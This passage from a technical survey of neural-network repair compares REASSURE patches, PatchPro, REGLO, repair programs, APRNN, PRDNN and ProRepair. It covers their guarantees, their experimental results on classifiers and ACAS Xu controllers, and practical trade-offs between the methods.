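The repair took 21.2 seconds, with more than 150,000 key points. The researchers then tested the network on 5,466 counterexamples from other slices and on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly:

| | Counterexamples fixed | Correct inputs broken |
|---|---|---|
| LP, last layer | 5,176 (94.7%) | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 5,250 (96.0%) | 650 (11.9%) |

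(The paper gives fine-tuning's generalization as 95.8%, which doesn't quite match its own count of 216 remaining failures.)

This is a strong result for generalization and drawdown, but the repaired network still violates property 8, since it gets 290 counterexamples wrong. The correct inputs apparently came from the same part of the input space, so the zero in the table is little evidence about encounters outside property 8.

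The fine-tuning comparison is also weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning trained on random samples from the ten slices, and the original network got only three of those wrong. Fine-tuning therefore had almost no failures to learn from, unlike the retraining loop, which adds a new counterexample in every round. A version that changes one layer and stops early fixed all 5,466 counterexamples when it edited either of the last two layers, and it broke fewer than 1% of the correct inputs. But it got 10 to 50 of its own training samples wrong, compared with three for the original network.

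Only the last layer could be repaired, and the solver proved that no edit to any other layer met the strengthened property. Because no activation function follows the last layer of an ACAS Xu network, the repaired network is an ordinary one, with no jumps and no extra computation. The experiment is therefore evidence for the step from regions to key points, but not for decoupling. The evidence for decoupling comes from the hidden layers of the two image classifiers.

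## Patch networks

A decoupled repair keeps every border in place, but editing one weight still changes the output wherever the matching unit is on. A patch network limits the change to the area around the fault. The original weights stay as they are, and the engineer adds the output of a small extra network:

f̂(x) = f(x) + h(x)

Here f is the original network and h is the patch, which should correct the output near the fault and be zero everywhere else. ReLU networks are continuous, so the correction has to fade out over some distance.

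### REASSURE

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, build one patch for each faulty linear region. Their method, REASSURE, works in four steps:

1. Run the network on the faulty input and record which units are on. Each unit's state gives one linear inequality, and together these describe the linear region A as all x with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i.
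2. Find the smallest affine correction p(x) = c·x + d that makes f(x) + p(x) an allowed output everywhere in A.
3. Build a gate, a small network whose output is 1 throughout A and 0 a short distance outside it.
4. Combine the correction and the gate into the patch h, and add h to the original output.

Step 2 is an LP that minimizes the largest value of |p(x)| in A. As in the earlier region repairs, checking the corners of A would be enough, but with hundreds of inputs there can be far too many to list. REASSURE uses LP duality instead. The largest value of a linear function over A equals the smallest value of a second LP, which can be merged into the first. The combined LP grows with the number of inequalities instead of the number of corners.

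Fu and Li illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 0 and 2, but it is 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). Both units are active at that point, so the output in that region is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Any correction must therefore subtract at least 1 at that corner. The correction 1/3 − x₁ − x₂/3 subtracts exactly 1 there and keeps the output at the region's other three corners within the limits. The correction printed in the paper, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, violates the lower limit because it reduces the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3.

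The gate in step 3 uses a ramp for each inequality:

s(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz)

The ramp is 1 when z is at least 0, and 0 when z is at most −1/γ. REASSURE sets z to bᵢ − aᵢ·x, so the ramp is 1 if x meets inequality i. With m inequalities, the gate is

g(x) = ReLU(s(b₁ − a₁·x) + … + s(bₘ − aₘ·x) − m + 1)

Inside A, every ramp is 1, so the gate is also 1. If x violates any inequality by 1/γ or more, the sum of the ramps is at most m − 1, so the gate is 0.

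The obvious last step would be to multiply p(x) by g(x), but a ReLU network can't multiply two of its own values. REASSURE uses a formula with a similar effect:

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

K is at least as large as |p(x)| everywhere in the input domain. When the gate g is 1, h equals p. When g is 0, both ReLUs output zero, so h is zero. For values of g in between, h is p moved towards zero by K(1 − g), stopping at zero.

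### Patching the small network

The small network from the previous two sections, f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), must output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. It outputs −0.5 and −1 instead. The two inputs lie in different linear regions, [0, 1] and [1, 2].

A constant correction in each region is enough. Adding −0.3 throughout [0, 1] brings f(0.5) to −0.8, and adding 0.8 throughout [1, 2] brings f(1.5) to −0.2. These are also the smallest corrections. Each input is at the midpoint of its region, so a sloping correction with the same value there would be larger at one end.

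The regions share the point x = 1, where both gates are 1. Two separate patches would add up to 0.5 there, which matches neither correction. REASSURE instead applies −0.3 to both regions and then adds the difference, 1.1, to the second. With γ = 10, the gate for [1, 2] rises from 0 at x = 0.9 to 1 at x = 1:

| x | Original output | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
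| 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.7 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The output at x = 2 is now −0.2, compared with 1.2 after the edit to the output weights. Unlike with decoupling, the output does not jump at the border, but it climbs by 1 within a band only 0.1 wide.

A larger γ makes this band narrower and steeper. The slope in the band is 1.1γ − 1, which is 10 for γ = 10 and 109 for γ = 100. A slope of 109 is hardly better than a jump for a controller. But if γ is below 2, the band reaches x = 0.5 and undoes the first repair.

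### What REASSURE guarantees

Fu and Li prove four main guarantees. They assume that the set of allowed outputs is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two allowed outputs.

- Soundness: the repaired network satisfies the property throughout every patched region, not only at the faulty input.
- Completeness: a patch always exists. In the worst case, p cancels f in the region and replaces it with a constant allowed output.
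- Minimality: no other repair that is affine in the region has a smaller largest change in the output. The decoupled method minimizes the change in the weights instead.
- Locality: regions that don't touch a patched region keep exactly the same outputs, and a touching region that satisfied the property still does.

The last guarantee covers the band at the edge. In a network with one output, the partly faded correction puts the output between its original and fully corrected values. Both values are allowed near the border, so every value between them is too. This argument doesn't apply to the small network, because its two regions have different requirements.

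Minimality and locality hold only when γ is large enough, and Fu and Li leave calculating a sufficient value to future work. An engineer who guesses γ therefore still needs a verifier to check the neighbouring regions.

Convexity also excludes either-or properties such as property 2 of ACAS Xu. As with the decoupled repair of property 8, the engineer has to choose one of the alternatives in advance, which makes the property stricter than necessary.

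### REASSURE's experiments

Fu and Li first repaired misclassified MNIST images on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Repairing 100 images raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. Retraining on the full training data plus the faulty images also reached 99.0%, but fine-tuning on the faulty images lowered accuracy to 81.9%, and a decoupled repair lowered it to 96.1%.

REASSURE also removed watermarks, which are images that a developer trains a network to label in a particular way as proof of ownership. It kept accuracy at 96.8% after removing 100 of them. Goldberger and colleagues' minimal modification method lowered accuracy to 87.5% after removing one watermark and to 5.1% after removing 100.

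The third experiment tested region repair on HCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with three inputs and 125 hidden units. The network must advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Fu and Li found 87 linear regions that violated this property and patched them all in 2.5 seconds. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, whereas a decoupled repair of the first hidden layer reduced it to 85.6%. They then checked 79 regions that had satisfied the mirror-image property for intruders on the right, and all of them still satisfied it after the repair.

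The repaired network is larger, however. Each HCAS patch adds 66 parameters on average, even after redundant inequalities are removed. The 87 patches add about 5,700 parameters, nearly twice the original network's roughly 3,000. A decoupled repair only doubles the number of parameters, no matter how many regions it covers.

For large image classifiers, REASSURE can start the patch at a late hidden layer, where there are fewer values to test. Fu and Li did this on a version of AlexNet with about 60 million parameters. The patches added 500,000 parameters on average, about 0.1% of what patches on the raw pixels would have needed. After 50 repairs, accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for the decoupled method. However, a patch that starts at a hidden layer is local only in that layer's values, so it can affect two photographs that look nothing alike.

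### PatchPro

Even a small neighbourhood of one image can contain a huge number of an image classifier's linear regions. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma et al., 2024) presents PatchPro, which therefore trains one patch for the whole neighbourhood. PatchPro starts from a list of images for which an attack has found adversarial examples. For each image xᵢ, the repair must make the network locally robust to pixel changes of up to r.

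An indicator checks whether the input lies in the neighbourhood of xᵢ and, if it does, switches on patch i. The patch is usually a single linear layer, and its output is added to the original scores. The indicator switches abruptly rather than gradually, so the output can jump at the edge of the neighbourhood.

PatchPro trains a patch using DeepPoly, the fast incomplete verifier, which computes an upper bound on how far each wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the neighbourhood. The training loss is the sum of the positive bounds, so a loss of zero proves the property. If the loss stays above zero, PatchPro halves the neighbourhood along the pixel that most influences the bound and trains again, for up to 25 rounds.

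On three MNIST networks, PatchPro repaired the neighbourhood of every listed image in all 45 combinations of network, radius and list length, with no loss of test accuracy. Lists of 50 images took 13 to 19 seconds, and lists of 1,000 took 12 to 21 minutes. PatchPro also repaired violations of property 2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks in an average of 21 seconds each, using a single patch as large as the original network. The repairs did not change the advisory for any of the 5,000 test inputs.

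Once the indicator has matched an input to a neighbourhood, though, a much simpler program could return the stored label. The patch's value for image classifiers therefore depends on what it does for images that are not listed. For these, PatchPro adds every patch trained for an image that the original network puts in the same class as the input.

Chi and colleagues report excellent results for other images, but the test favours the method. After the repair, 93.4% of CIFAR-10 test images withstood a strong set of attacks on VGG19, and 88.3% did on ResNet18. These figures exactly match the two networks' accuracies on unaltered images because the test chooses the patches from the unaltered image and keeps them fixed while the attack changes the pixels. A deployed system receives only the altered image. If the original network misclassifies that image, the system would add the wrong patches.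 Chi and colleagues suggest first detecting adversarial examples with a separate, sampling-based method.

The choice of patch strongly affects how many images are repaired. A single patch applied to all the listed images repaired only 8% to 18% of them.

PatchPro's proofs of repair cover only MNIST and ACAS Xu, although the paper's abstract claims provable repair in every case "across multiple high-dimensional datasets". For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, PatchPro attacks each image, records the values in a late layer and trains on the smallest box that contains them. Other altered images may produce values outside that box, so the method gives no guarantee on these two datasets, as the paper explains.

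### REGLO

Local robustness concerns one image at a time. Global robustness requires that for every input x in a set and every permitted change Δ, the outputs at x and x + Δ differ by at most ε. Individual fairness is a special case where only protected attributes may change.

REASSURE can't express a requirement whose counterexamples are pairs of inputs. *REGLO*, by Fu, Wang and colleagues, also finds the faulty linear regions, but it repairs them by editing the output weights instead of adding a patch.

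Their main theorem reduces the search for a pair to the search for a single point. If two nearby inputs have very different outputs, the network must be steep somewhere between them. Suppose outputs of the small network may differ by at most 0.05 for inputs up to 0.1 apart. Any counterexample then requires a slope of more than 0.5 in size. The slope is −1 on [0, 1], so that region is suspect, while [1, 2] is flat and can't contain a counterexample. (The paper's formula divides by the full width of the range of changes, 0.2 here, which gives a more cautious threshold of 0.25.)

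REGLO uses mixed-integer programming to find the steepest linear region, excludes it, and searches again until no remaining region exceeds the steepness limit. It then solves a convex problem to find the smallest change to the output weights that meets the limit in all the regions it found. The new weights can make other regions too steep, so REGLO repeats both steps. Because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, the process eventually ends with the property satisfied. A solution always exists, but only because setting all the output weights to zero meets the limit, which makes the network's output constant.

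In the fairness and traffic-sign experiments, Fu and colleagues replaced the full search with random sampling and repaired 30 areas. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these results:

- On German Credit, two applicants who differ only in age should get outputs within 0.01 of each other. Before the repair, 75.5% of the sampled pairs violated this. The paper reports 0.0% afterwards, but also a pair whose outputs differ by 0.028, so the percentage is presumably rounded.
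- Accuracy on German Credit fell from 76.6% to 75.6%. It fell to 69.3% when the repair targeted ages 25 to 54, although the paper puts the drop at less than 0.9%. That is almost exactly where FaVeR's credit networks ended, and the explanation may be the same: a network that gives nearly everyone the same answer.
- On a traffic-sign classifier, the attack found violations for every sampled input before the repair and none after it. But the verified bound on the output difference was still between 2.3 and 7.6, and the limit was 0.5, so the property remained unproved.

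The results on three small security data sets are stronger. REGLO satisfied the property on all three, with accuracies of 93.1% to 98.6%, and took between 3 seconds and 9 minutes. VGRP, a method that alternates training and verification, took more than two hours on two of the data sets and reached its 24-hour limit on the third.

### Repair programs

A patch can be a short program instead of a neural network. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, insert a few lines of code just before a trained classifier's last layer. One of their programs sets feature 3 to feature 100 plus 3.267, feature 136 to feature 2 divided by feature 51, and feature 121 to −3.761.

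Patching a network by replacing some features with multiples of others can work because attacks tend to change a small subset of the features by a large amount, and many features are strongly correlated. In one CIFAR-10 network, an attack changed feature 4 a lot and feature 8 much less, and the two had a strong negative correlation. Replacing feature 4 with a negative multiple of feature 8 could therefore remove much of the attack's effect while keeping most of the information in feature 4.

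Choosing the features is the hard part, since there are 256 to 512 of them and a program can have up to ten lines. The search tool, DefEnSyn, starts with a million random one-line programs and scores each by its accuracy on 750 images, both unaltered and attacked. It then samples two-line programs, favouring the features that appeared in high-scoring programs, and continues this way up to ten lines. It keeps the 30 best programs that each modify a different set of features, and the deployed network applies one of them at random to each input.

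The table shows accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet test images, in percent:

| Network | Attack | Unaltered images, before and after | Attacked images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Square, small change to every pixel | 79.7 / 79.5 | 7.7 / 77.4 |
| DeiT | Square, small change to every pixel | 79.2 / 78.8 | 5.0 / 76.4 |
| ResNet18 | Square, limited total change | 71.4 / 71.2 | 56.0 / 71.0 |
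| ViT | Square, limited total change | 69.3 / 69.3 | 54.2 / 69.2 |
| ResNet18 | Pixle, few pixels | 71.0 / 70.0 | 10.7 / 40.8 |
| ResNet18 | Sparse-RS, few pixels | 71.8 / 70.5 | 6.6 / 65.0 |

Each search took 0.9 to 2.2 hours. Adversarial training on ConvNeXt took 49 hours and reached 52.0% accuracy on attacked images, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 66.1%.

These are large gains, but Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen describe the method as an empirical defence without guarantees. They tested attackers who can see the network's scores by querying it but can't see its weights. These attacks compare the scores from successive queries, and choosing a program at random each time makes that comparison noisy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disrupting the attacker's search rather than removing adversarial examples. If so, a complete verifier would still find adversarial examples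 in each of the 30 patched networks.

### Whether a local correction teaches the network anything

The main objection to patches is that such a local correction fixes one case but not the cause of the error. REASSURE's MNIST results fit this objection. The 100 repaired images came from the 10,000 test images, so they account for the whole rise in accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%.

Chi and colleagues tested REASSURE more directly by generating ten new adversarial examples in the neighbourhood of each repaired image. The patches corrected between 0.3% and 10.8% of the new examples on two fully connected networks, and between 2.7% and 50.9% on a convolutional network. An adaptive attack still succeeded in every neighbourhood. Each patch covers infinitely many inputs, as Fu and Li promise, but a linear region of an image classifier is so small that a slightly different adversarial example falls outside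 it.

The patch can also worsen the network's performance inside the patched region. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that, in tests on controllers for assistive robots, REASSURE met the constraints but made the controller considerably worse in the repaired regions. The comparison comes from developers of a competing method, whose guarantee covers only the listed inputs.

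Fu and Li reply that the method is meant to be local, because changing a weight can affect inputs far from the fault, and repairing a new failure can bring back an old one. They also argue that a faulty input almost always has infinitely many faulty neighbours in its linear region, and that the patch fixes those too. For engineers who want wider generalization, they suggest patching a late hidden layer. PatchPro also aims for wider generalization, by sharing patches between images of the same class.

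The case for patching is convincing when an engineer can list every faulty region. On HCAS there were 87, and patching all of them removed the violation. In such a network, each new counterexample identifies a whole region to patch, and the process must end because the number of regions is finite. The retraining loop has no such guarantee. For image classifiers the list would be far too long, and patching one region at a time can't make them robust.

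Even for a network with few inputs, an engineer should measure locality instead of assuming it. On ACAS Xu, Chi and colleagues found that REASSURE's patches corrected 92.2% of counterexamples that the repair hadn't used, but also changed the advisory on an average of 85.1% of the test inputs. That seems to contradict the locality guarantee, and they don't explain it. One possible cause is that γ was too small. The band's width also depends on the size of aᵢ, so an inequality with small coefficients produces a wide band, and the correction can spread far beyond its intended region.

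## Choosing between weight edits, decoupled layers and patches

A weight edit, a decoupled repair and a patch can all correct the same counterexample. A weight edit keeps the same layers and changes only their weights, but the other two produce a larger program to deploy, which has to work with the runtime, the hardware and the verifier.

### What has to run after the repair

Tao and colleagues timed a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units on a batch of 10,000 digit images. The original network and the version repaired by APRNN, their weight-editing tool, both took 0.2 seconds. The decoupled version took 0.35 seconds.

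A decoupled layer needs an on/off signal from another copy of the network, which an ordinary ReLU layer cannot receive. General runtimes can implement the layer with comparisons and multiplications, but an accelerator designed for convolutions and ReLUs may have to run those steps on a slower processor. The network's output can also jump between nearby inputs, so a verifier needs a way to bound it despite those jumps.

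REASSURE's patches contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, so most tools can handle them, but they are large. The digit classifier has 89,610 parameters, and each patch adds 164,851 before any redundant inequalities are removed. Each patch also adds about 400 ReLU units to a network that has 200, which gives a verifier more units to split on. PatchPro needs extra code to decide which patch to switch on. It also returns a network even when training ends without a proof, so engineers have to check whether there is one.

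| | Weight edit | Decoupled layer | REASSURE patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Unchanged | Two linked copies | Extra ReLU branches |
| Parameters after 100 repairs of the digit classifier | 89,610 | At most 179,220 | Up to 16.6 million |
| Output | Continuous | Can jump at a border | Continuous, but can be very steep |
| Guarantee | Points, and regions of up to about 16 dimensions using corners, or more using bounds | Points, lines and flat two-dimensional sets | Whole linear regions around listed inputs |
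| Side effects | Possible anywhere | Wherever the edited units are on | Near the patched region, if the gate is steep enough |

### After the hundredth repair

Weight edits and decoupled repairs don't make the network grow with each repair, but a later repair can undo an earlier one. To prevent this, the engineer has to keep every old counterexample as a constraint, and the list of constraints eventually becomes too long for the solver. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) lengthened the list from 10 images to 100 in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*. As it grew, APRNN and the decoupled tool PRDNN sometimes ran out of memory or found no solution, particularly on data sets with many classes.

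Accuracy can fall long before that. Tao and colleagues used APRNN on a digit classifier with GELU, a curved activation function common in transformers. Repairing one image lowered accuracy on clean digits by 0.05 percentage points, repairing ten lowered it by 13.2, and repairing 100 lowered it by 42.2. A ReLU network of the same size lost only 1.3 points after 100 repairs.

Patches have the opposite problem. Old patches keep working, but the network grows as more are added. Patches can also conflict: Tao and colleagues point out that if two inputs in the same linear region have incompatible requirements, REASSURE returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. Running the repaired network on the full list of inputs reveals the error and takes almost no compute.

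### The APRNN experiments

Tao and colleagues, who developed APRNN, ran the most detailed comparison of the three families. One of them, Aditya Thakur, also worked on PRDNN. The team rewrote PRDNN to run on a GPU and to use the same networks and repair lists as APRNN.

In the first test, the tools repaired three digit classifiers on 100 foggy images. All the tools corrected every listed image. The table gives drawdown on 10,000 clean digits, generalization on 9,000 other foggy digits (both in percentage points) and repair time.

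| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.1 / 23.3 / 187 s | 0 / 0 / 490 s |
| 9 layers, 100 units wide | 2.7 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.6 / 9.2 / 11 s | 0 / 0 / 1,503 s |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | 1.4 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 s | 0 / 0 / 15,356 s |

APRNN generalized best on every network, but the original networks classified fewer than 20% of the other foggy digits correctly, so even the best repaired network got only about half of them right. The tools also edited different layers. On the largest network, PRDNN changed the second layer and APRNN the seventh. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment on photographs, the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of method, so some of APRNN's lead may come from the layer it edited.

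A table of corrected answers matched REASSURE's scores, took less than a second to build and raised the time for 10,000 images only from 0.2 to 0.26 seconds. Such a table is worth trying before a patch when the goal is to fix a list of individual inputs.

The lookup program was much slower for regions because it solved a linear program to test whether each input belonged to one. Checking whether an input lies in a five-dimensional box takes only ten comparisons, so this result makes lookup seem slower than it is for boxes.

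The second test used five foggy images of the digit 8, each rotated to seven angles. The repaired network had to recognize every blend of an image's seven versions as an 8. Although each image has 784 pixels, the blends of seven images form a region of at most six dimensions.

APRNN repaired all five regions in 59 seconds. Accuracy on other foggy eights rose from 36.5% to 97.5%, and accuracy on clean digits rose by 0.07 points. PRDNN can't handle regions with more than two dimensions, so the researchers gave it 3,187 flat pieces sampled from the five regions. PRDNN took 3,834 seconds and raised accuracy on the other foggy eights to 90.5%, but the repaired network still violated the full property. The gains on foggy eights are hard to interpret because that test group contained no other digits. A network biased toward labelling any foggy digit as an 8 would also score well, and testing on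 clean digits wouldn't necessarily reveal the bias.

REASSURE didn't finish repairing the flat pieces within a day. Repairing a smaller list of 500 linear regions took 9,958 seconds and didn't affect other images. The repair increased the network from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and the repaired network needed a minute and 8 GB of GPU memory to classify one image.

APRNN repaired two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, on 50 misclassified images at a time. PRDNN ran out of memory on both. Repairing natural adversarial examples took 49 minutes on ResNet152, with a drawdown of 1.33 points, and 61 minutes on VGG19, with a drawdown of 0.72 points. On foggy photographs, ResNet152 had a drawdown of 1.32 points and generalization of 19 points, while VGG19 had 0.02 and 23 points. The generalization test used the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog, so it doesn't show whether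 the repair helps with new photographs.

In the sample output published with the code for *APRNN*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) show drawdowns on the natural adversarial examples of 3.15 points for ResNet152 and 1.86 for VGG19, more than twice the figures in the paper. They warn that the solver and hardware can cause differences, but the saved repaired networks produce the same higher numbers, so the code and the paper may reflect different versions of the experiment. According to the release, this test needs 384 GB of memory and a GPU with 48 GB. The repairs use the Gurobi solver, whose free academic licence excludes commercial work.

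The ACAS Xu test used 24 small five-dimensional boxes in which network N2,9 violated at least one of its five properties. APRNN repaired the boxes completely in 56 seconds. PRDNN took 848 seconds to repair 1,368 points sampled from the boxes, and violations remained between those points. REASSURE was not part of this test.

| Result outside the 24 boxes | APRNN | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Known violations fixed, out of 169,625 | 100% | 92.58% |
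| Correct points broken, out of about 283.8 million | 0.60% | 0.45% |

The 0.60% amounts to about 1.7 million points. If the two sets of points have the same sampling density, the repaired network violates its properties on roughly ten times as many points outside the boxes as the original did. Repairing only the known faulty boxes therefore probably made the network less safe overall, even though it scored perfectly on generalization. APRNN's other ACAS Xu repair covered the full input sets of all five properties, which rules this out.

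### What rival developers found

Every comparison discussed here comes from a group with its own tool. Ma and colleagues compared the same three tools with ProRepair, their own weight-editing method, on a six-layer digit classifier. They repaired 100 images for each of 15 types of corruption, and the table gives averages.

| Tool | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Repair time |
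|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |

The averages include mild corruptions that the original network already handled well. On fog alone, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 81.9% with ProRepair, 56.2% with APRNN and 30.0% with PRDNN, and didn't change with REASSURE. Both research groups found that APRNN generalizes better than PRDNN and that REASSURE barely generalizes, and this shared finding is more trustworthy than either group's claim about its own tool.

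The two groups report different results for repairing regions with APRNN. Tao and colleagues report that it lost less than 0.5 points of accuracy when it repaired 16-dimensional regions on a small digit classifier. Ma and colleagues tested a network of the same size and saw losses of up to 20.1 points. In their tests, APRNN repaired only 8 of 36 ACAS Xu networks. One of the failures was N2,9, which Tao and colleagues had repaired after dividing the input sets into 27,600 pieces, whereas Ma and colleagues used just over 500. APRNN's success seems to depend heavily on how its user divides the region. This is a practical drawback, but it also means that 8 out of 36 probably understates what the tool can do.

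ProRepair repaired all 36 networks, but Ma and colleagues don't report how closely the repaired networks agree with the originals. Networks repaired by the retraining loop had a median agreement of about 99.5% with the originals.

Ma and colleagues also repaired larger image classifiers that contained backdoors, using 50 images that carried the trigger. In one of the worst cases, a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 5.4% after APRNN's repair and 8.4% after PRDNN's, but only to 96.7% after ProRepair's. Two methods without guarantees also received 1% of the training data. I-REPAIR, which fine-tunes selected weights, kept accuracy at 96.6% but corrected only 6% of the 50 images. SEAM, which makes the network unlearn the backdoor, corrected 90% of them, but accuracy fell to 80.5%. A small sample of clean data therefore didn't make up for a weaker repair method, although the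 test didn't include retraining on the full data.

ProRepair can also handle regions with far more dimensions. It repaired 49 of 50 digit images when all 784 pixels could change by up to 0.001 each, and 41 of 50 colour photographs at 160 dimensions. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, also use bounds instead of corners, and claim better results than earlier editing methods on image classifiers and a language model.

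### Which to try first

Retraining is a sensible first choice for small controllers because it has the best evidence of preserving the original behaviour, though it can take hours. Weight edits suit most other cases because they don't complicate deployment. Decoupled layers and patches are worth their extra complexity only in narrower cases. No study has tested the recommendations below as a procedure.

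| Situation | Try first | Switch if |
|---|---|---|
| Individual errors in a classifier, training data available | Fine-tune on the errors together with the original data | Errors remain or accuracy drops: edit the last layer with an LP |
| Individual errors, no training data | Last-layer LP for a large network; ProRepair if the errors share a cause, such as fog or a backdoor | The LP has no solution: edit an earlier layer |
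| Safety rule, about five inputs and a few hundred units | Retrain on counterexamples, with a verifier in the loop; use the original network to label samples if the training data are missing | Retraining stalls or verification times out: ProRepair, or APRNN on the whole input set |
| Region of 6 to 16 dimensions with a short list of corners | APRNN | It has no solution, runs out of memory or loses accuracy: ProRepair |
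| Small changes to hundreds of inputs | ProRepair | The bounds never prove the property: PatchPro for a short list of images, robust training otherwise |
| Unfair decisions about listed people | PROF | The network starts giving nearly everyone the same answer: retrain with more varied data |
| Points or flat slices that no ordinary edit can repair | Decoupled hidden layer | The output drives a controller, or the runtime or verifier can't handle it: retrain |
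| Few faulty linear regions, and behaviour elsewhere must not change | REASSURE | Tests find changes elsewhere, or the patches become too large or steep: retrain |
| Approved weights that nobody may change | Lookup table for points, box checks with a backup program for regions | The list keeps growing: train and approve a new network |
| Fixed accelerator or file format | Weight edit or retraining | Neither works: train a larger network that still fits the hardware |

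## How much accuracy repaired networks keep

Most figures for the accuracy lost in a repair come from the repair tool's developers. Independent evidence is scarcer, and most of it concerns methods that offer no guarantees and correct misclassified images rather than violated properties. It still shows what repairs typically break and which measurements miss the damage.

### Sixteen methods on the same five networks

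*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to the 249-layer DenseNet121 for ImageNet photographs. The study excluded 19 of 36 candidate methods because they were not open source or the researchers could not reproduce or adapt them.

The evaluation used separate images for training, repair, choosing the best repaired version and the final test. Some tool developers had repaired networks on test images or used those images to choose a repaired version, which makes the results look better than they are.

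The table groups the methods by how much of the network they change. "Errors fixed" is the share of the original network's mistakes that the repair corrected. "Images broken" is the share of all test images that the original network got right and the repaired one got wrong.

| What the method changes | Methods | Relative change in accuracy | Errors fixed | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, by retraining | 6 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
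| Chosen layers | 2 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Chosen units or weights | 8 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Retraining looks best for accuracy on average, but the averages appear to leave out its worst results. The study covers 16 methods and five networks, but has results for only 63 of the 80 combinations. In five of the 17 missing cases, the repair cut accuracy by more than 10%, and all five used retraining methods.

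Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual predictions change. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later edits do less damage, in one case fixed 36.49% of the errors but introduced new errors on 12.39% of all test images. Those figures fit a ResNet18 classifier that started at 65.54% accuracy on 10,000 test images, where the repair would have fixed about 1,257 images and broken about 1,239. Accuracy would hardly change, although about a quarter of the images would switch between right and wrong.

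No method was best at fixing errors while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct answers. Repair fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases, and 10 of those used retraining.

Three methods never lowered accuracy, but two of them changed very little. GenMuNN fixed nothing on four of the five networks. VeRe was run on only one network, where it corrected the output for about four of 5,000 test images and made it wrong for about three. The third method, FSGMix, fine-tunes on extra images that resemble the failures. Its result is more impressive, but Jianjun Zhao, one of the study's authors, also helped develop FSGMix.

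### What the guarantees protected

Only three of the 16 methods use verification or constraint solving:

- REASSURE guarantees the property on the linear regions it patches. It needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, so it ran on two of the five networks.
- 3M-DNN uses a verifier to search for small changes in several layers. It ran on four networks and ran out of memory on DenseNet121. To save time, You and colleagues let it change only one part of each network.
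- VeRe uses bounds from verification to choose which units to change and by how much.

PRDNN, APRNN and SpecRepair are on the list of 36, but the study did not run them, so there is almost no independent evidence on the tools with the broadest guarantees.

REASSURE is meant to change a network only locally, and its results are consistent with that. Repairing the digit classifier caused new errors on seven of 5,000 test images (0.14%). However, adversarial attacks succeeded about a tenth more often after the repair.

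3M-DNN broke no images on the digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, but it broke 3.24% on a face classifier, about 64 of 1,976, because its guarantee covers only the repaired inputs. It also widened that classifier's error gap between racial groups by 44%, the largest increase in the study. The gap is still small in absolute terms, having risen from 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale where zero is perfectly fair.

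### Larger networks and a claim that did not hold up

Repairs worked less well on the larger networks. Apricot, which trains 20 extra networks to work out how to adjust the weights, fixed over 70% of the digit classifier's errors and raised its accuracy by 1.18%. On ResNet18 it fixed 2.62% of errors and slightly lowered accuracy, and on DenseNet121 it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

Task difficulty, as well as size, could explain this, because the larger networks also had harder tasks. DenseNet121 chooses among 1,000 classes, and the digit classifier among ten. But *ArchRepair* (2021) reports a similar failure on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs. Neither its own method nor any of the six others it tested improved DenseNet121, and developers have little reason to exaggerate a failure of their own tool.

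The comparison also tests a specific claim about side effects. *NeuRecover* (2022) presents a method that searches for new weights and uses the network's training history to avoid breaking correct answers. It reports better results than an existing search-based method because it prevents such breaks more reliably. In the study by You and colleagues, NeuRecover broke more images than Arachne, an older search-based method, on all three networks where both ran:

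| Network | Broken by NeuRecover | Broken by Arachne |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.38% | 0.41% |
| Faces | 0.96% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.37% | 0.75% |

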